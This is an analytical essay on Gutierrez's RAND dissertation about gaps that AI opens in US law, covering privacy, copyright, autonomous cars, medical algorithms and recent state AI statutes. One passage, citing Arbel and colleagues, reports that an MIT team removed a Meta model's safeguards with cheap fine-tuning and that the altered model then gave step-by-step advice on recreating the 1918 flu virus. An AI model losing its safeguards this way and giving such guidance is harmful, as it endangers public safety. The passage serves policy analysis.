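# Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez's RAND dissertation on the regulatory gaps AI creates in the United States

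## What is a regulatory gap, and how did Gutierrez search for them?

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez submitted his doctoral dissertation, *The Unforeseen Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Society*, in January 2020 at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, which is part of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization in California. RAND published it as RGSDA319-1. The dissertation examines how well existing US rules fit AI, since most were written before anyone had to consider the technology. Gutierrez reviewed 241 scholarly articles and found 50 regulatory gaps in them, meaning places where AI leaves US law or policy inadequate. He concluded that governments can close most of these gaps by adapting existing rules.

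The dissertation has two research questions. The first is which gaps exist in US regulation because of AI's applications and methods. The second is what trends appear across all the gaps, and what people who have to plan for the technology could learn from them. An application is what an AI system is for, such as driving a car or reading an X-ray. A method is how the system works, such as a neural network, which learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A single method can serve many applications, so a legal problem that comes from a method may turn up in several fields of law.

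### Four kinds of gap

Gutierrez uses "regulatory gap" to mean a case where public policy no longer deals adequately with an issue that society faces, here because of a technology. Calling a rule inadequate requires a judgment about what it is supposed to achieve. In a literature review, the scholars who wrote the articles make that judgment first, and the reviewer then accepts or rejects their account.

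The definition also leaves out most of what people mean when they complain that the law is behind the times. Gutierrez took his framework from Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales who had argued for years against the loose version of that complaint. Her early article *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* pointed out that most new technology creates no need for the law to catch up. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device, and the ordinary rules still apply to the newest model of car. She was interested in the cases where a technology does disturb a legal field. In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, Bennett Moses (2007) listed some of the pairings that had drawn lawyers' attention: organ transplants and property law, computer hacking and criminal law, and the rise of industry and the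 law of accidents.

Bennett Moses (2007) argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* that new technologies raise a small number of distinct legal problems, which recur with each invention, and that the metaphor of a race between law and technology obscures them. Gutierrez adapted her scheme into four types of gap and illustrated each with an older technology.

An uncertainty gap exists when it is unclear how an existing rule classifies something new. Gutierrez's example is the telegraph. American law put heavy duties on common carriers, businesses such as railroads and shipping lines that carry goods for anyone who pays. Telegraph companies also served anyone who paid, but they carried messages instead of goods, and nineteenth-century state courts disagreed about whether the carriers' duties applied to them. In 1910 Congress settled the question for interstate business by adding telegraph companies to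 the carriers it regulated.

A targeting gap exists when it is clear which cases a rule covers, but those cases don't match the rule's goal. The rule may be over-inclusive, covering cases that do nothing for its goal, or under-inclusive, missing cases that would serve it. Gutierrez's example is fingerprint evidence. Rules of evidence exist to let courts reach reliable findings, but those developed before fingerprinting made no provision for this new and useful way of identifying a person.

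Paternity tests illustrate the obsolescence gap, where a technology makes a rule irrelevant or too costly to enforce. For centuries the law presumed that a married woman's husband was the father of her child, largely because nobody could prove otherwise. Blood tests and then DNA tests removed that reason. Many states still keep some form of the presumption to protect family stability, so a rule can be only partly obsolete if it loses its original justification but has another.

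The fourth type, the novelty gap, occurs when a technology creates a kind of behavior that needs tailored government action. Gutierrez's example is genetic discrimination. Before laboratories could test for inherited risks, insurers couldn't turn down healthy applicants because of a gene, so legislatures had no reason to forbid it. Congress banned genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers in the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008.

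Sorting the gaps by type matters because each type calls for a different remedy. A court or an agency can often resolve an uncertainty by interpretation. A poorly targeted rule needs an amendment, and an obsolete one may need repeal. Only a novelty gap requires government to create something new, so whether existing US law can handle AI depends heavily on how many of the 50 gaps are novelty gaps.

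The boundaries between the types are not sharp, though. If a court had ruled that telegraph companies were not common carriers, that would have ended the uncertainty, but a critic could then have called the law under-inclusive, since telegraph customers needed much the same protection as railroad customers. Whether a scholar describes a problem as uncertainty or as bad targeting can depend on what the courts have decided by the time the scholar writes.

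### What Calo supplied

Gutierrez drew on Bennett Moses to classify gaps by the type of problem they present. For the subject matter, he started from *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), a survey for newcomers to the field by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. It organizes the debate under five themes.

Calo's first theme, justice and equity, covers AI that works worse for some groups than for others and AI that helps officials make important decisions about people, such as whom to parole. The second, use of force, covers autonomous weapons and who is responsible for their mistakes. The third, safety and certification, covers how safe a driverless car has to be, who should check, and what to do about software that does work for which a human would need a license. The fourth, privacy and power, covers systems that infer intimate facts from trivial ones and the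 advantage a few companies gain from holding far more data than anyone else. The last, taxation and displacement of labor, covers lost jobs and the income tax revenue lost with them.

Calo called his list of five themes idiosyncratic, and said that his test for including a topic, if he had one, was sustained attention from academics and policymakers. He mostly avoided particular laws and doctrines. He noted that the list lacked "any systemic review of the ways AI challenges existing legal doctrines", and gave free speech and intellectual property as areas that such a review would cover.

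Gutierrez justified his project by taking that remark to mean that nobody had reviewed the question systematically. The remark doesn't quite support that reading, because Calo wrote "systemic", not "systematic", and was describing what his own inventory left out, not the state of the literature. Gutierrez's case for a systematic review doesn't depend on the quotation, though, because readers can't tell what is missing from a list that one well-placed expert draws up from experience. Calo said as much when he invited others to criticize his choice of topics.

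Like Bennett Moses, Calo rejected the idea that law is simply too slow, calling it common but misguided. He compared the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 with the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The act works badly today because Congress based it on assumptions about electronic messages that the internet overturned. The commission, which is the consumer protection agency, has had little trouble because its ban hardly depends on what technology a company uses. The same invention can therefore create a gap under one statute but not another, depending on how legislators drafted each, so a reviewer has to examine the rules one at a time.

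The five themes served Gutierrez as a starting set of headings, and he revised them into eight as the articles came in.

### The search

In a systematic review, the researcher sets the rules for searching and screening published literature before knowing what the search will find, which makes the method appealing for a question like this one. It is standard in medicine but less common in legal scholarship, where authors generally pick the cases and articles that bear on their argument.

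Gutierrez began by testing three keyword strategies. In each database he looked at the 200 newest titles and counted how many were relevant to his questions. He chose the narrowest strategy, which combined the phrase "artificial intelligence" with words about policy. This kept the number of results manageable, but it would have missed work that used only narrower terms such as "autonomous vehicles", "robots" or "machine learning".

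He then dropped every database in which fewer than 10 percent of the sampled titles were relevant. The remaining four returned 5,240 records, or 3,626 after he removed duplicates. Screening titles and abstracts cut these to 423, and a closer reading left 241. These were published between 1976 and February 2018.

Gutierrez extracted the gaps from these articles and gave each one five labels, including its theme, which of the four types it was, whether an application or a method of AI had caused it, and which level of government it concerned. The labels make it possible to answer the second research question because they let a reader group and count separate legal complaints.

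### What the database rule could miss

The 10 percent rule removed two very large collections, Scopus, a general index of research across the sciences and social sciences, and JSTOR, an archive of academic journals. The dissertation reports how many records each held and what share of the sampled titles were relevant. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of how many relevant records the rule excluded, though Gutierrez did not do this calculation.

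| | Relevant among sampled titles | Records | Implied relevant titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scopus (dropped) | 13 of 200 (6.5%) | 20,074 | about 1,300 |
| JSTOR (dropped) | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 5,686 | about 200 |
| The four kept databases | about 27% on average | 5,240 | about 1,390 |

On these figures, the two dropped databases held about 1,500 relevant titles, slightly more than the four databases he kept. The rule measured the proportion of titles that were relevant, and a huge database can have a low proportion but still contain many relevant titles.

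Both totals are certainly too high. The samples consisted of the newest titles, and interest in AI policy was new. Calo found no congressional hearing on AI before 2016, and articles from the 1980s and 1990s probably discussed regulation less often than those from 2017. The calculation also overshoots for the databases Gutierrez kept. It predicts about 1,390 relevant titles there, but only 423 records remained after he removed duplicates and read the abstracts. If the databases he dropped had shrunk in the same proportion, around 450 of their records would have remained. He would already have had some of these from elsewhere, but the total is still about as many as he carried forward.

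Two hundred titles is also a small sample. With 13 relevant titles out of 200, the true rate among comparable records in Scopus could plausibly be between 4 and 11 percent, so Scopus may have missed the threshold partly by chance. JSTOR's rate was low enough that chance probably doesn't explain why it fell short.

The rule was practical. Gutierrez was working alone, and in Scopus he would have had to go through about fifteen titles to find a relevant one, compared with about four in the databases he kept. Missing an article also doesn't necessarily mean missing a gap. He found 50 distinct gaps in 241 articles, so many of the articles must have overlapped, and another 200 might mostly have repeated what he had.

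The harder problem is that the rule tilts the sample toward US law reviews. A collection of US law reviews passes a test of relevance to US regulation almost automatically, because nearly everything in it concerns American law, while a general index fails because its articles on regulation sit among thousands on engineering and medicine. The tilt is partly useful in a study of American law, since law professors know the doctrines. But a hospital physicist or a software engineer may discover that a particular technique cannot satisfy a regulation long before a law professor writes about the problem, and people in those jobs publish elsewhere. The dissertation finds that its sources attributed gaps to applications of AI more often than to methods. That may be where most gaps arise, but it is also what one would expect from a literature written largely by lawyers, who encounter AI in products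 such as cars and medical devices.

### The limits he admits

Gutierrez acknowledges that he was the only coder, so he alone decided which articles were relevant, what counted as a gap and which labels it received. Reviews in medicine commonly have two readers work separately, then use their rate of disagreement to see how much depends on personal judgment. Gutierrez's written protocol partly makes up for the lack of a second reader, because other researchers can use it to retrace his search and challenge particular decisions. But it does not measure how often a second reader would have called an uncertainty gap a targeting gap, and the telegraph example suggests that this could happen fairly often. I expect this problem to affect the exact number of gaps in each category more than the existence of most of the 50 gaps.

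He also worked without a fixed definition of AI. No definition was generally agreed on, and Calo describes AI as an umbrella term for many techniques that imitate some aspect of human or animal thought. A strict definition would have forced Gutierrez to exclude articles that used the term differently. "AI" in the review is therefore, in effect, whatever an article's author called AI, over a period of more than forty years. Early in that period, researchers put much of their hope in programs that manipulated symbols by logical rules, but by 2017 most of the excitement was about systems that learn from large amounts of data. A gap identified in an article about the first kind of system may not apply to the second.

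The last limit Gutierrez acknowledges is that the newest article in the review dates from February 2018, almost two years before he submitted the dissertation. Law review articles can take a year or more to appear, so the technology they describe is older still, and predates the public release of chatbots built on large language models. In *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, a short summary for the Brookings Institution, Gutierrez presented the review as reassurance that AI does not demand major changes to how governments make policy, but added that future applications and methods "may tell a different story".

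## Which fifty gaps did the review find, and what has become of them?

Gutierrez sorted the 50 gaps into eight themes by revising Calo's five. He kept use of force and safety and certification. He narrowed "privacy and power" to privacy, and "taxation and displacement of labor" to displacement of labor. He split justice and equity into accountability, the classification of individuals, and the justice system. He also added personhood, which concerns how far the law should treat AI systems as it treats people.

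| Theme | Articles cited | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood | 69 | 8 |
| Use of force | 51 | 7 |
| Privacy | 45 | 5 |
| Accountability | 38 | 6 |
| Displacement of labor | 15 | 2 |
| Classification of individuals; safety and certification; justice system | 35; 27; 5 | 22 across the three |

The article counts add up to 285, more than the 241 articles in the review, so some articles must appear under more than one theme. The number of articles on a theme is a poor guide to how many gaps it has. The three themes in the last row have about three article listings per gap, while the other five have nearly eight.

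Part of the difference probably comes from what counts as one gap. Dozens of scholars can argue over a single question about autonomous weapons, whereas safety rules are spread across separate statutes and agencies, and each rule can fail on its own. The counts therefore don't measure how serious a theme's problems are. One of the disputes about weapons, for example, is over how the Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon system in a 2012 directive. Gutierrez reports that scholars argue several weapons in the US inventory meet the definition, while the government's position was that no such weapons existed yet. He attributes some of the difficulty of international negotiations to this confusion. The department reissued the directive in 2023 but kept the core of the definition, a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

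### Uncertainty: records that companies hold

The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before a search, but under the third-party doctrine, people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in *United States v. Miller* (1976), about bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), about the phone numbers a suspect had dialed. Bank customers know the bank sees their checks, and a list of dialed numbers reveals fairly little.

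AI makes both assumptions harder to defend. A voice assistant may have to send recordings from inside a home to its manufacturer in order to work. Software can also infer intimate facts from ordinary records, such as a pregnancy that the customer never told anyone about. It is hard to say whether a person has voluntarily disclosed either the recordings or the inference. This is an uncertainty gap because the doctrine exists, but courts have to decide whether it covers these new kinds of record.

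In June 2018, four months after the newest article in the review, the Supreme Court decided *Carpenter v. United States*. Investigators looking into a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's cellphone location records, with 12,898 location points, from his phone companies without a warrant. The Court ruled 5–4 that obtaining the records was a search and that police generally need a warrant for them, even though a company holds them. Chief Justice John Roberts stressed how much such records reveal about a person's life. He also reasoned that phone users don't share their location in any ordinary sense, because a phone logs it automatically and modern life is hard to manage without one.

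Roberts called the decision narrow and did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, so the Court made an exception to the doctrine without replacing it. Lower courts had to decide how far the exception reaches, and they disagreed about geofence warrants, which police use to ask a company such as Google to identify every device that was near a crime scene. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that these warrants are unconstitutional. The Fourth Circuit allowed the evidence in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case the Supreme Court agreed to review in January 2026.

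The gap extends beyond location records. A log of someone's conversations with a chatbot can reveal at least as much as a record of their movements, which favors protection under one part of Roberts's reasoning in *Carpenter*. The other part weighs against protection, because the user types every message deliberately, much as the suspect in *Smith* dialed each number, and may find it easier to do without a chatbot than without a phone.

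### Under-inclusion: works without a human author

US copyright law protects original works of authorship, but the Copyright Office refuses to register a work that no human created. AI systems now produce pictures and text that would qualify if a person had made them. Gutierrez labeled this an under-inclusion gap. The argument is that copyright exists to encourage people to produce creative works, and that they have less reason to invest in making and publishing machine-made works if anyone may copy them.

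Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, brought the case that tested the exclusion. He applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named the Creativity Machine, a system he had built, as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused. A federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the appeals court for the District of Columbia did so in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

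The appeals court based its decision on the text of the Copyright Act. The act gives ownership to the author at the outset, but a machine cannot own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, an author's surviving spouse and children can inherit certain rights, and transferring a copyright requires a signature. The judges concluded that these provisions make sense only if authors are human, and left it to Congress to decide whether the law should change.

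On that reading, human authorship is part of the rule, and whether there is a gap depends on what the law is meant to achieve. If the goal is to support human creators, the law should exclude machine-made works. If it is instead to have as many creative works as possible, the exclusion could be a defect, but only if copyright would bring about more of them. That is doubtful when a system can generate a picture in seconds for almost nothing. The case for calling the law under-inclusive is strongest for works that take substantial money or effort to produce with AI but are easy to copy.

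*Thaler* was an easy case in one respect, because Thaler had named the machine as the only author. The appeals court said that its ruling doesn't prevent people from copyrighting works they make with the help of AI. It is harder to decide how much a person has to contribute. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office said that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control over the result, but that a person can claim the parts they wrote or drew, or a creative arrangement of generated material. In 2023, it had refused to register an image that the artist Jason Allen said he had made using at least 624 prompts, after he declined to exclude the machine-made parts from his claim. The courts have answered the question about works with no human author, but the question of how much a person must contribute looks more like an uncertainty gap.

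### Over-inclusion: the drunk passenger

Colorado punishes drunk driving far more severely when it kills someone. Gutierrez imagines a drunk passenger in a fully autonomous car that malfunctions and kills someone. The passenger has no control over the car, but Colorado law "appears to make no distinction" between human and automated decisions, so the state might hold the passenger responsible as an impaired driver.

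He called this over-inclusion because the law exists to keep impaired people from controlling vehicles, and punishing a passenger doesn't serve that purpose. The threat of a homicide charge could even do harm by discouraging someone who has been drinking from using their own car when it can safely drive itself home.

But the label depends on how courts would read the statute. Colorado's vehicular homicide law applies to someone who "operates or drives" a vehicle while under the influence, and that conduct must be the proximate cause of the death, meaning a cause close enough for the law to assign responsibility. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a person who merely chose a destination was operating the car, and that this, not the malfunction, caused the death. Colorado's courts have read "drive" broadly enough to cover a drunk person in actual physical control of a parked car,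 so the first argument isn't absurd for an owner sitting behind a steering wheel. Until a court accepts both arguments, this is at least as much an uncertainty gap.

When Gutierrez submitted the dissertation, nobody could buy a fully autonomous car, and only a small group of Waymo customers near Phoenix had ridden in one without a human at the wheel. By 2026 the company's driverless cars were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week. Most of these passengers are unlikely to be charged with drunk driving, since they don't own the car and have no means of driving it. A privately owned car that can drive itself everywhere but still has a steering wheel would fit Gutierrez's example much better. The driver-assistance systems in many cars today don't fit it, because they require a human to supervise, and a drunk supervisor poses the kind of danger that drunk-driving laws were meant to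 prevent.

In 2017, Colorado passed a statute that permits an automated system to drive without a human if it can obey the traffic laws. The statute leaves liability for a crash to existing law, so it doesn't settle whether the passenger is liable. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, proposed a more direct solution in 2019. Under its model act, a company that vouches for an automated driving system becomes the vehicle's legal driver while the system is in control.

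### Obsolescence: small crashes and expensive proof

Working out who was at fault in an ordinary minor collision usually costs little. The drivers give their accounts, a police officer may write a report, and the insurers apply familiar rules about following distance and right of way. If software was driving, the injured person may instead have to sue the manufacturer under product liability law and prove that the car was defective. In many states, proving a defective design means showing that a safer alternative was feasible.

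That can require an expert to examine the software and the car's sensor records. A neural network may have no faulty line of code, so the expert has to test how the system behaves in similar situations and compare it with some alternative. This work could easily cost more than repairing a bumper. People with small claims would still have a right to compensation, but few would find it worth using. The gap counts as obsolescence because of this cost.

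Gutierrez also describes a rule that would lose its purpose. In 1988, California voters required insurers to reward safe drivers with a 20 percent discount. The owner of an autonomous car could keep a spotless record and collect the discount "without having 'driven' a single mile". Insurers could still apply the rule easily, but it would no longer encourage careful driving.

Cost is less of a problem for large claims. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed one person and badly injured another. With that much at stake, the plaintiffs' lawyers could afford to recover data and hire experts. The verdict does little to help someone with a small claim, such as a dented door, who still can't afford that work.

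Gutierrez's label may understate the ways around the problem. An insurer can pay its customer and then pursue the manufacturer, and one that handles hundreds of similar crashes can spread the cost of an investigation across them. A robotaxi company may also prefer to settle a small claim rather than argue about its code. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report many crashes involving automated driving. The reports help reveal patterns, though they don't establish that a defect caused a particular crash.

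Britain dealt with the problem in its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim first, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove a software defect, and any dispute about the code is between the insurer and the manufacturer, which can afford it. American law has generally kept the ordinary burden of proof, so the gap remains for small crashes wherever insurers and manufacturers don't settle.

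### Novelty: medical algorithms that keep learning

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks high-risk medical devices before companies may sell them. The manufacturer submits evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective, and generally has to return to the agency before making a change that could affect its safety or effectiveness. This works for devices that stay the same between approvals, but an algorithm that keeps learning from patients may change substantially within a month.

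Gutierrez gave the example of software that reads X-rays and constantly adjusts how it makes a diagnosis. Such software is difficult or impossible to test in a randomized controlled trial, because the version tested may no longer be in use when the trial ends. The FDA's procedures also did not provide for products that revise their conclusions daily from large flows of data. He therefore classified the problem as a novelty gap and expected the agency to solve it by adapting its standards.

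His account makes the old system sound somewhat stricter than it was. FDA rules allow evidence other than randomized trials for devices. Most AI devices also reach the market by a less demanding route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. But the main difficulty remains under these alternatives, because the evidence describes one version of the software and doctors will use another.

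The FDA had begun to work on this before Gutierrez finished. In an April 2019 discussion paper, it observed that the algorithms it had allowed so far were typically "locked", meaning they gave the same result each time for the same input. It proposed that manufacturers of algorithms that change submit a plan for future changes along with the device. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

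In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For the X-ray software, it might plan to retrain the system on images from a new type of scanner, specify the test data, and commit to releasing the update only if the software misses no more tumors than before. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan still generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

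This closes much of the gap for software that a company updates in planned steps. It helps less with Gutierrez's example, a system that learns continuously from individual patients. The guidance allows automatic updates, but the manufacturer has to specify in advance what may change and how it will check the result. Such a plan is harder to write when the learning is less predictable.

### Two issues the literature neglected

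A review of published articles cannot find a gap that nobody has written about. Gutierrez added two case studies on subjects the literature had neglected: facial recognition and the effect of autonomous cars on city property taxes.

Gutierrez dropped taxation as a theme, but the property tax case covers part of it. The case concerns city governments, while most of the 50 gaps are at the federal and state levels. People pay more for housing near their work partly to avoid a long commute. If they can sleep or work in a self-driving car, an extra half hour of travel bothers them less, so some will move farther out, where land is cheaper. Demand for homes in the city then falls relative to demand outside it. A city taxes only property inside its own borders, so it can lose revenue even if the total value of housing in the region rises.

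How much a city would lose depends on more than the cars. Some people live in cities for reasons unrelated to commuting, and land now used for parking could become taxable housing. A city could also raise its tax rate to make up for lower property values, but many states limit such increases, and a higher rate gives residents another reason to leave. Unlike the rule in the Colorado example, the property tax would clearly apply, but it might not raise enough to pay for the city's services.

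Facial recognition was already in use when Gutierrez wrote. The software measures a face in a photograph and searches a database for similar faces, so a police force with access to driver's license photos can try to identify people who have never been arrested. San Francisco barred its own agencies from using the technology in May 2019. That December the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, reported that many of the algorithms it had tested produced more false matches for some racial groups than for others, often 10 to 100 times as many.

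In January 2020, the month Gutierrez submitted the dissertation, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his license photo to an image from a store's security camera. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. Illinois has required private companies since 2008 to get a person's consent before collecting a scan of their face, and it lets people sue companies that don't. Congress has passed no comparable general law, so a person's protection depends largely on where they live and on whether a company or the police ran the search.

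## Do the findings show that existing US law can absorb AI?

Gutierrez answered his second research question, about trends across the gaps, by counting the labels he had given them. Each gap has one type, but some have two labels for timing or cause, or several for the level of government they concern, so those totals exceed 50.

| What the label records | Counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Uncertainty 21, under-inclusion 10, obsolescence 10, novelty 6, over-inclusion 3 | 50 |
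| Timing | Present 27, future 24 | 51 |
| Level of government | Federal 35, state 30, local 7 | 72 |
| Cause | Applications 47, methods 5 | 52 |

The overlap is largest for levels of government because the federal government and the states share responsibility in many fields, but 15 of the gaps don't concern the federal government. The timing labels also matter because nearly half of the gaps were still predictions when Gutierrez wrote.

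Gutierrez mistakenly wrote that under-inclusion is the rarest type of gap, at 6 percent, but his table shows that over-inclusion is. A legislature closes an under-inclusion gap by extending a rule to more cases, and an over-inclusion gap by making an exception. By the table's figures, gaps that call for extending an existing rule to AI are about three times as common as gaps that call for exempting AI from one.

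### From 12 percent to "largely adequate"

Of the 50 gaps Gutierrez identified, only the six novelty gaps (12 percent) require government to create something new. The other 44 arise under existing rules, which government can clarify or amend. From this, he concluded that the status quo is "largely adequate" and that the country doesn't appear to need a specialized AI agency in the short term. Some scholars had wanted one. Andrew Tutt, for example, argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) for a federal regulator that would review certain algorithms before companies could sell them.

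In his Brookings summary, Gutierrez went further and wrote that adapting existing policies can close even the novelty gaps. He found "few, if any" cases in which AI requires an overhaul of government.

That addition makes the conclusion easier to defend, but it also makes the 12 percent figure almost irrelevant. If adaptation can also close novelty gaps, the conclusion would hold even if all 50 gaps were novel. Only a problem that existing institutions couldn't handle, however much lawmakers amended their rules, could count against it. Few technologies have produced such a problem. Atomic energy did, and in 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government ownership of fissionable material. Plausibly, nothing in the articles Gutierrez read called for a response on that scale. But a technology can leave many rules working badly without requiring such a response.

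### Unequal gaps and slow repairs

The tallies of the 50 gaps give the same weight to one about marriage between humans and robots as to one about the social safety net if AI puts large numbers of people out of work.

Gutierrez identified two gaps under displacement of labor, the safety net and education, and classified both as novel. American unemployment insurance is mostly designed for people between jobs. It replaces part of a worker's wages for up to 26 weeks in most states, and payroll taxes on employers fund it. If AI permanently reduced the demand for human labor, more people would need support for longer while the payrolls taxed to fund it shrank. Schools and training programs would have to prepare people for work without knowing which skills would keep their value. Both gaps involve federal, state and local government.

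These two gaps are 4 percent of the total but a third of the novelty gaps, so novelty's 12 percent share depends heavily on weighting all gaps equally. If each labor gap counted ten times as much as the others, novelty would make up about 35 percent of the weighted total. The factor of ten is arbitrary, but the future of unemployment insurance seems clearly more important than robot marriage.

Gutierrez was cataloging gaps rather than measuring their severity, and weighting them would have added more personal judgment to a study with one coder. A better reply is that a very large problem doesn't necessarily need a new kind of institution. In March 2020, two months after he submitted the dissertation, Congress extended unemployment benefits to self-employed and gig workers and added $600 a week to payments. Existing state unemployment offices ran the program. Many applicants waited weeks for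 their money, and the Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud in unemployment insurance during the pandemic cost $100 billion to $135 billion. Still, the offices delivered a policy very different from the one Congress had designed them for. The precedent is weaker for a permanent loss of jobs, because Congress borrowed to pay for a temporary emergency and would need a lasting source of revenue for anything longer.

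Gutierrez's conclusion that existing rules are "adequate" makes sense only if the word means adaptable, since he identified 50 places where the rules don't work well as they stand. Interpretation may settle many of the 21 uncertainty gaps, but closing the other 29 may require rewriting rules.

Even rules that can be adapted to new technology can go years without being updated. The FDA took more than five years to finish its guidance on medical algorithms that change, even though it wanted to solve the problem. Efforts to update email privacy law have gone worse. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the 1986 statute that Calo criticized, lets the government obtain some older emails without a warrant. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419–0 to require one, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Court rulings and email companies' own policies have since provided much of the protection,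 but the statute remains out of date.

Gutierrez could answer that this is an objection to Congress rather than to his finding, because the same legislators would also have to pass a statute to create a specialized AI agency. That answers anyone who thinks a new agency would be a quick fix, but it doesn't help people who have to live under the unamended rule in the meantime.

### General AI and the case for regulating the technology

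All of the applications in the reviewed articles were narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, such as driving or reading X-rays. None were general AI, which could do most of the tasks a person can. Besides his caveat about future AI, Gutierrez limited his claim about an agency to the short term. Those qualifications are fair, but the review provides no direct evidence about how well the law handles more general systems.

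This matters because today's leading models are much broader than anything in the sample. The same model can help draft a contract, interpret a medical scan and find weaknesses in a company's network. Existing law can deal with many of these uses separately. Fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses, and a doctor who relies on a bad answer from a chatbot can still commit malpractice. This approach is harder to apply to the company that trains the model, which may release it before anyone knows how people will use it. Gutierrez linked 47 of his gaps to applications, so his findings are least useful at the earlier stage of training and release.

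In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin argued that government should regulate AI as a technology, including during research and development, in addition to regulating particular uses. They pointed out that models learn to do things their designers didn't program, and that some of these abilities surprise the developers. ChatGPT, for instance, turned out to play chess well, although OpenAI had trained it as a language model. Models are also easy to copy, hard to understand from the inside and increasingly able to act on their own. Developers haven't solved the alignment problem of making sure that a system respects human values while it pursues its goals.

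They opened with an experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million training a language model and had built in safeguards against dangerous requests. When someone asked how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, the model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice on recreating the virus.

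Arbel and colleagues acknowledged that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. Federal law already bans such weapons and restricts who may possess the reconstructed 1918 virus. A defender of existing law could therefore argue for stricter checks on laboratories and on companies that sell synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. But those checks cover only one danger. If a developer released a model with many possible misuses, regulators in each field would have to discover the problem separately, and the developer couldn't take back copies people had already downloaded.

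They concluded that legal doctrines developed for existing technologies are "ill-equipped" to handle the risks of highly capable AI. They favored a precautionary approach with oversight before harm occurs, backed by lawsuits and legislation.

In 2024 they also found plenty of good legal scholarship on specific applications, such as accidents involving autonomous vehicles, but very little on whether to regulate AI itself. If legal scholars had largely ignored that question six years after Gutierrez's search ended, his review was unlikely to find many gaps of this kind, so the absence of such gaps from his list of 50 isn't good evidence that the law had none.

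Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, is a prominent defender of the opposite view. He has argued for years that consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law already cover most harms from AI, and that governments should add rules only where those laws prove insufficient. Federal agencies also increasingly assert that existing law is enough to govern AI-related harms, according to ML Strategies (2026), a Washington consulting firm. But the agencies' position is weak evidence on its own, because they answer to a president who wants as little AI regulation as possible.

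The better argument for relying on existing law is that technology-specific rules become outdated, as the 1986 privacy statute did. A law about AI has to define which systems it covers. If it does so by the amount of computing power used in training, developers may soon be able to build equally dangerous models with less. The law would not cover those models, which would create a new regulatory gap.

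Much of the disagreement is about whether the law can wait for harm to happen. Lawsuits and prosecutions, which generally come afterward, work reasonably well if the harm is limited and the defendant can pay for it, as in most car crashes and many cases of fraud, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. American law already requires advance approval for airliners, nuclear plants and many drugs, so Arbel and colleagues are proposing to apply a familiar kind of regulation to a new subject. Gutierrez could reasonably call that adaptation, but it would be a much larger change than "largely adequate" suggests.

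### What lawmakers have done since

California passed the first major state law aimed at developers of the most powerful models. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It protects employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't require the government to approve a model before release. A state agency must review the law's definitions every year, which partly addresses the concern about computing thresholds.

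New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025. Its final version resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect in January 2027.

Congress has spent more effort on whether to block state AI laws than on writing its own. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that the moratorium would have blocked targeted state regulation and "replaced it with nothing", since Congress had offered no federal rules in its place. General state laws, such as those against fraud, would mostly have stayed in force, so the proposal made sense only if those laws were good enough. LawAI predicted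 that any new moratorium would need to include substantive federal policy to have a realistic chance of passing.

President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that made preemption (federal law overriding state law) an explicit aim and called for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework", as ML Strategies reported. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

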